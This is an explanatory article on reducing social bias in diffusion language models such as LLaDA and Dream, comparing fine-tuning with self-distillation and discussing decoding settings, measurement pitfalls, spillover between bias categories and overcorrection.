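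Fine-tuning reduced bias more than self-distillation did in all three models and did not significantly lower any other score. Self-distillation lowered all three models' mathematics scores by 3.6 to 7.6 points and barely changed Dream's average bias.

At the default settings, fine-tuning raised LLaDA's accuracy from 70.3% to 96.5% on ambiguous questions and from 94.2% to 96.5% on disambiguated ones. Refusing to choose is wrong on disambiguated questions, so the model did not improve by refusing to choose on every question. Self-distillation raised accuracy on ambiguous questions to 82.1% but lowered it slightly on disambiguated ones, to 93.4%.

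The loss in mathematics may come from self-distillation's training texts, which were much longer and consisted of the model's own reasoning about social questions. Saito and colleagues also kept the wrong answers, which the original self-distillation method discards, because discarding them would have removed the biased responses they wanted to correct.

The comparison gives fine-tuning an advantage, because BBQ builds its questions from a limited set of templates. Many training questions must therefore have closely resembled test questions, and only fine-tuning supplied the right answers to them. The higher knowledge scores of the fine-tuned LLaDA models probably reflect practice with multiple-choice answers, since BBQ questions teach little history or chemistry. The researchers trained each model only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The results are good evidence that correct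 answers are a better training signal than a biased teacher's predictions, but weaker evidence about distillation from a corrected teacher or into a new network.

### One setting can give the wrong answer

A diffusion language model can fill in one word at a time or several at once, in larger or smaller blocks, and in different orders. Saito and colleagues tested the original, self-distilled and fine-tuned versions of LLaDA under 24 combinations of these settings. The bias score, now measured over all the ambiguous questions together, ranged from 0.095 to 0.153 for the original model, from 0.049 to 0.118 for the self-distilled model, and from 0.006 to 0.169 for the fine-tuned model.

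Under most settings, the fine-tuned model had a lower bias score than the other repaired model. It scored 0.086 or less under every setting except the one with the smallest blocks and the most words per step, where it scored 0.169 and the original model scored 0.130. A company that tested the repair at the default settings and then switched to that fast mode could make the bias worse without knowing it.

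The number of usable answers also matters, because the bias score ignores responses that contain no readable choice. In the fast mode, these made up 41% of the fine-tuned model's responses. Dream's fast-mode bias scores are meaningless because so few of its answers were readable. The original model gave a readable choice for only 0.4% of the questions and had a perfect bias score of zero, while the self-distilled version gave one for 0.1% and scored 1.0, the worst possible.

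Ordinary language models have similar problems. Saito and colleagues cite earlier studies in which bias scores, and even the ranking of models by bias, changed with the wording of the prompt or the randomness of the output. In a pilot, they tried using another language model to judge the answers, but the judging model's safety training sometimes interfered, and some answers contained reasoning that fitted more than one option.

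A model that makes no mistakes can also have a nonzero bias score. If the stereotyped answer is correct in 53 of 100 disambiguated questions, a model that gets everything right scores (53 − 47)/100, or 0.06. This probably happened in the tests on race and ethnicity, where five fine-tuned versions of LLaDA and Dream all scored 0.054. The two LLaDA versions among them answered about 99% of all disambiguated questions correctly, so their scores must mostly reflect how often the stereotyped answer was correct in the sample.

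### When lost ability looks like less bias

In 2021, Nicholas Meade, Elinor Poole-Dayan and Siva Reddy surveyed five debiasing techniques for language models. Better scores on bias tests often came with a loss of language ability, which made it hard to tell whether a technique had reduced bias or merely damaged the model. The techniques also reduced racial and religious bias less consistently than gender bias.

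The confusion arises because chance performance on many tests counts as fairness. On StereoSet, a model that picks words at random gets the ideal stereotype score of 50. Suppose damage makes a model choose at random in a share q of cases and leaves its other choices unchanged. Its stereotype score S and its language score L both move towards 50:

new S = 50 + (1 − q)(S − 50)

new L = 50 + (1 − q)(L − 50)

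If a repair makes a model choose at random on half of the test items, a stereotype score of 62 improves to 56 and a language score of 90 drops to 70, although the repair has removed no stereotype. A repair should therefore lower the stereotype score by more than the fall in language ability would predict. If random choices alone explained the MAFIA gender adapter's drop in language score from 84.2 to 70.4, they would also shrink any preference for stereotypes by 40%. CrowS-Pairs has no language score, so a test on it needs a separate measure of ability, such as perplexity.

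Later results suggest that debiasing need not damage a model's other abilities. Saito and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which debiasing lowered accuracy on other tasks, especially when it changed the model's weights, but their own fine-tuned models kept their abilities in mathematics, instruction-following and general knowledge. The difference may depend on how much of the model's language has to change. Learning to write "can't be determined" when a question gives no evidence leaves most of it alone, while learning to treat "he" and "she" as interchangeable affects a large share of ordinary sentences. Freezing the old weights doesn't prevent the damage, as GEEP's lower scores on GLUE showed.

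### Reducing one bias and raising another

The average bias score can hide changes in individual categories. Self-distillation left Dream's average almost the same, at 0.138 before and 0.135 after, but the score for disability fell from 0.350 to 0.191 while four others rose:

| Category | Original Dream | Self-distilled |
|---|---|---|
| Physical appearance | 0.248 | 0.278 |
| Religion | 0.098 | 0.133 |
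| Sexual orientation | 0.057 | 0.176 |
| Race combined with social class | 0.054 | 0.114 |

The increase for sexual orientation is the largest, but that category has only 74 ambiguous questions, so it reflects only about nine answers. The increase for race combined with social class is more reliable because it is based on 954 questions.

Saito and colleagues also added fairness terms to the training loss, which push the probabilities of words for different groups towards one another. The simplest term compares the two people named in a question:

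penalty = | log p(first person) − log p(second person) |

With this term, self-distillation made Dream's answers much more extreme. Compared with the original model, the disability score rose from 0.350 to 0.661, and the sexual orientation score fell from 0.057 to −0.595, far past neutral. The average score rose only from 0.138 to 0.154 because the negative score offset the positive ones, but the average absolute score doubled from 0.14 to 0.28. At the default settings, this version also failed to give a readable choice for about 24% of the questions.

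A broader term that equalised the likelihood of words within 159 groups, such as "he", "she" and "him", worked better. The groups covered all eleven categories. Self-distillation with this term brought Dream's average down to 0.020, although the score for religion still rose slightly, to 0.108. Covering more attributes therefore reduces the risk of spillover but doesn't eliminate it. The word lists can also introduce oddities, because software built them partly from word frequencies. One group contained "gay", "queer" and "plumber", so the term penalised the model for assigning any of these words a higher probability than the others in a given place.

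Reducing bias for one attribute can plausibly affect bias for another in any network, because attributes share features. The clearest earlier example is the MAFIA adapter for race, which nearly tripled the gap for religion. Bias can also move to groups defined by two attributes together. For example, a classifier might be right for 90% of white men and Black women but only 70% of white women and Black men. If the four groups are equally large, accuracy averages 80% for each sex and each race, so checking sex and race separately shows no gap.

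### Overcorrection

Several debiasing attempts have overcorrected. The ADELE adapters reversed BERT's association between men and science, and Claude Haiku 4.5's question-answering scores showed a clear bias against stereotypes. Tripathy and Buckmann cite two studies, from 2024 and 2025, that also observed overcorrection in instruction-tuned models.

Whether training overshoots depends partly on its target. A penalty on the size of a gap is lowest when the gap is zero, so it also discourages a gap in the opposite direction. Preference training that always favours the less stereotyped answer has no such stopping point, because each example rewards moving further in the same direction and only the limit on distance from the original model restrains the change. Questions with factual answers also provide a stopping point. For example, the disambiguated BBQ questions penalise a model that always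 picks the grandson.

A penalty with the right target can still overshoot, as Dream's score for sexual orientation shows. During training, the penalty discouraged differences in the probabilities of single words, but the test measured the choice at the end of a long answer. Researchers should report the sign of each bias score as well as its size, since a score of −0.3 reflects just as much unequal treatment as a score of 0.3.

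### Side effects of the route and of the fairness objective

Comparing results with and without fairness terms helps show whether the training method or the fairness term caused a loss in ability. Self-distillation lowered LLaDA's mathematics score to 71.8% without a fairness term and to between 70.8% and 72.2% with one, while fine-tuning left it at 75.1% to 75.7% with or without one. The loss therefore came from self-distillation rather than the fairness terms. For Dream, the fairness terms caused the loss in instruction following. Fine-tuning alone raised its score from 67.9% to 70.4%, but adding two of the three fairness terms, each tested separately, lowered it to about 63%.

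Levelling down also comes from the objective. A loss that penalises the gap between groups can be lowered by worsening results for the better-served group, whether it trains a student, a module or the original weights. Overcorrection and most spillover can also arise with any of these methods, because they depend on the training examples and on which attributes the loss covers. Switching methods won't fix these problems, but setting a minimum accuracy for each group or testing more attributes might.

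Other side effects depend on the method. A distilled student model may lose the most accuracy on difficult cases, as in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Add-on modules can interfere with one another when combined. Fine-tuning can overwrite abilities that no test covers, and the loss is permanent if nobody kept a copy of the old weights. An operator who discovers such damage after release can detach a module immediately, but has to replace a fine-tuned model or a student with the earlier model, which still has its original bias.
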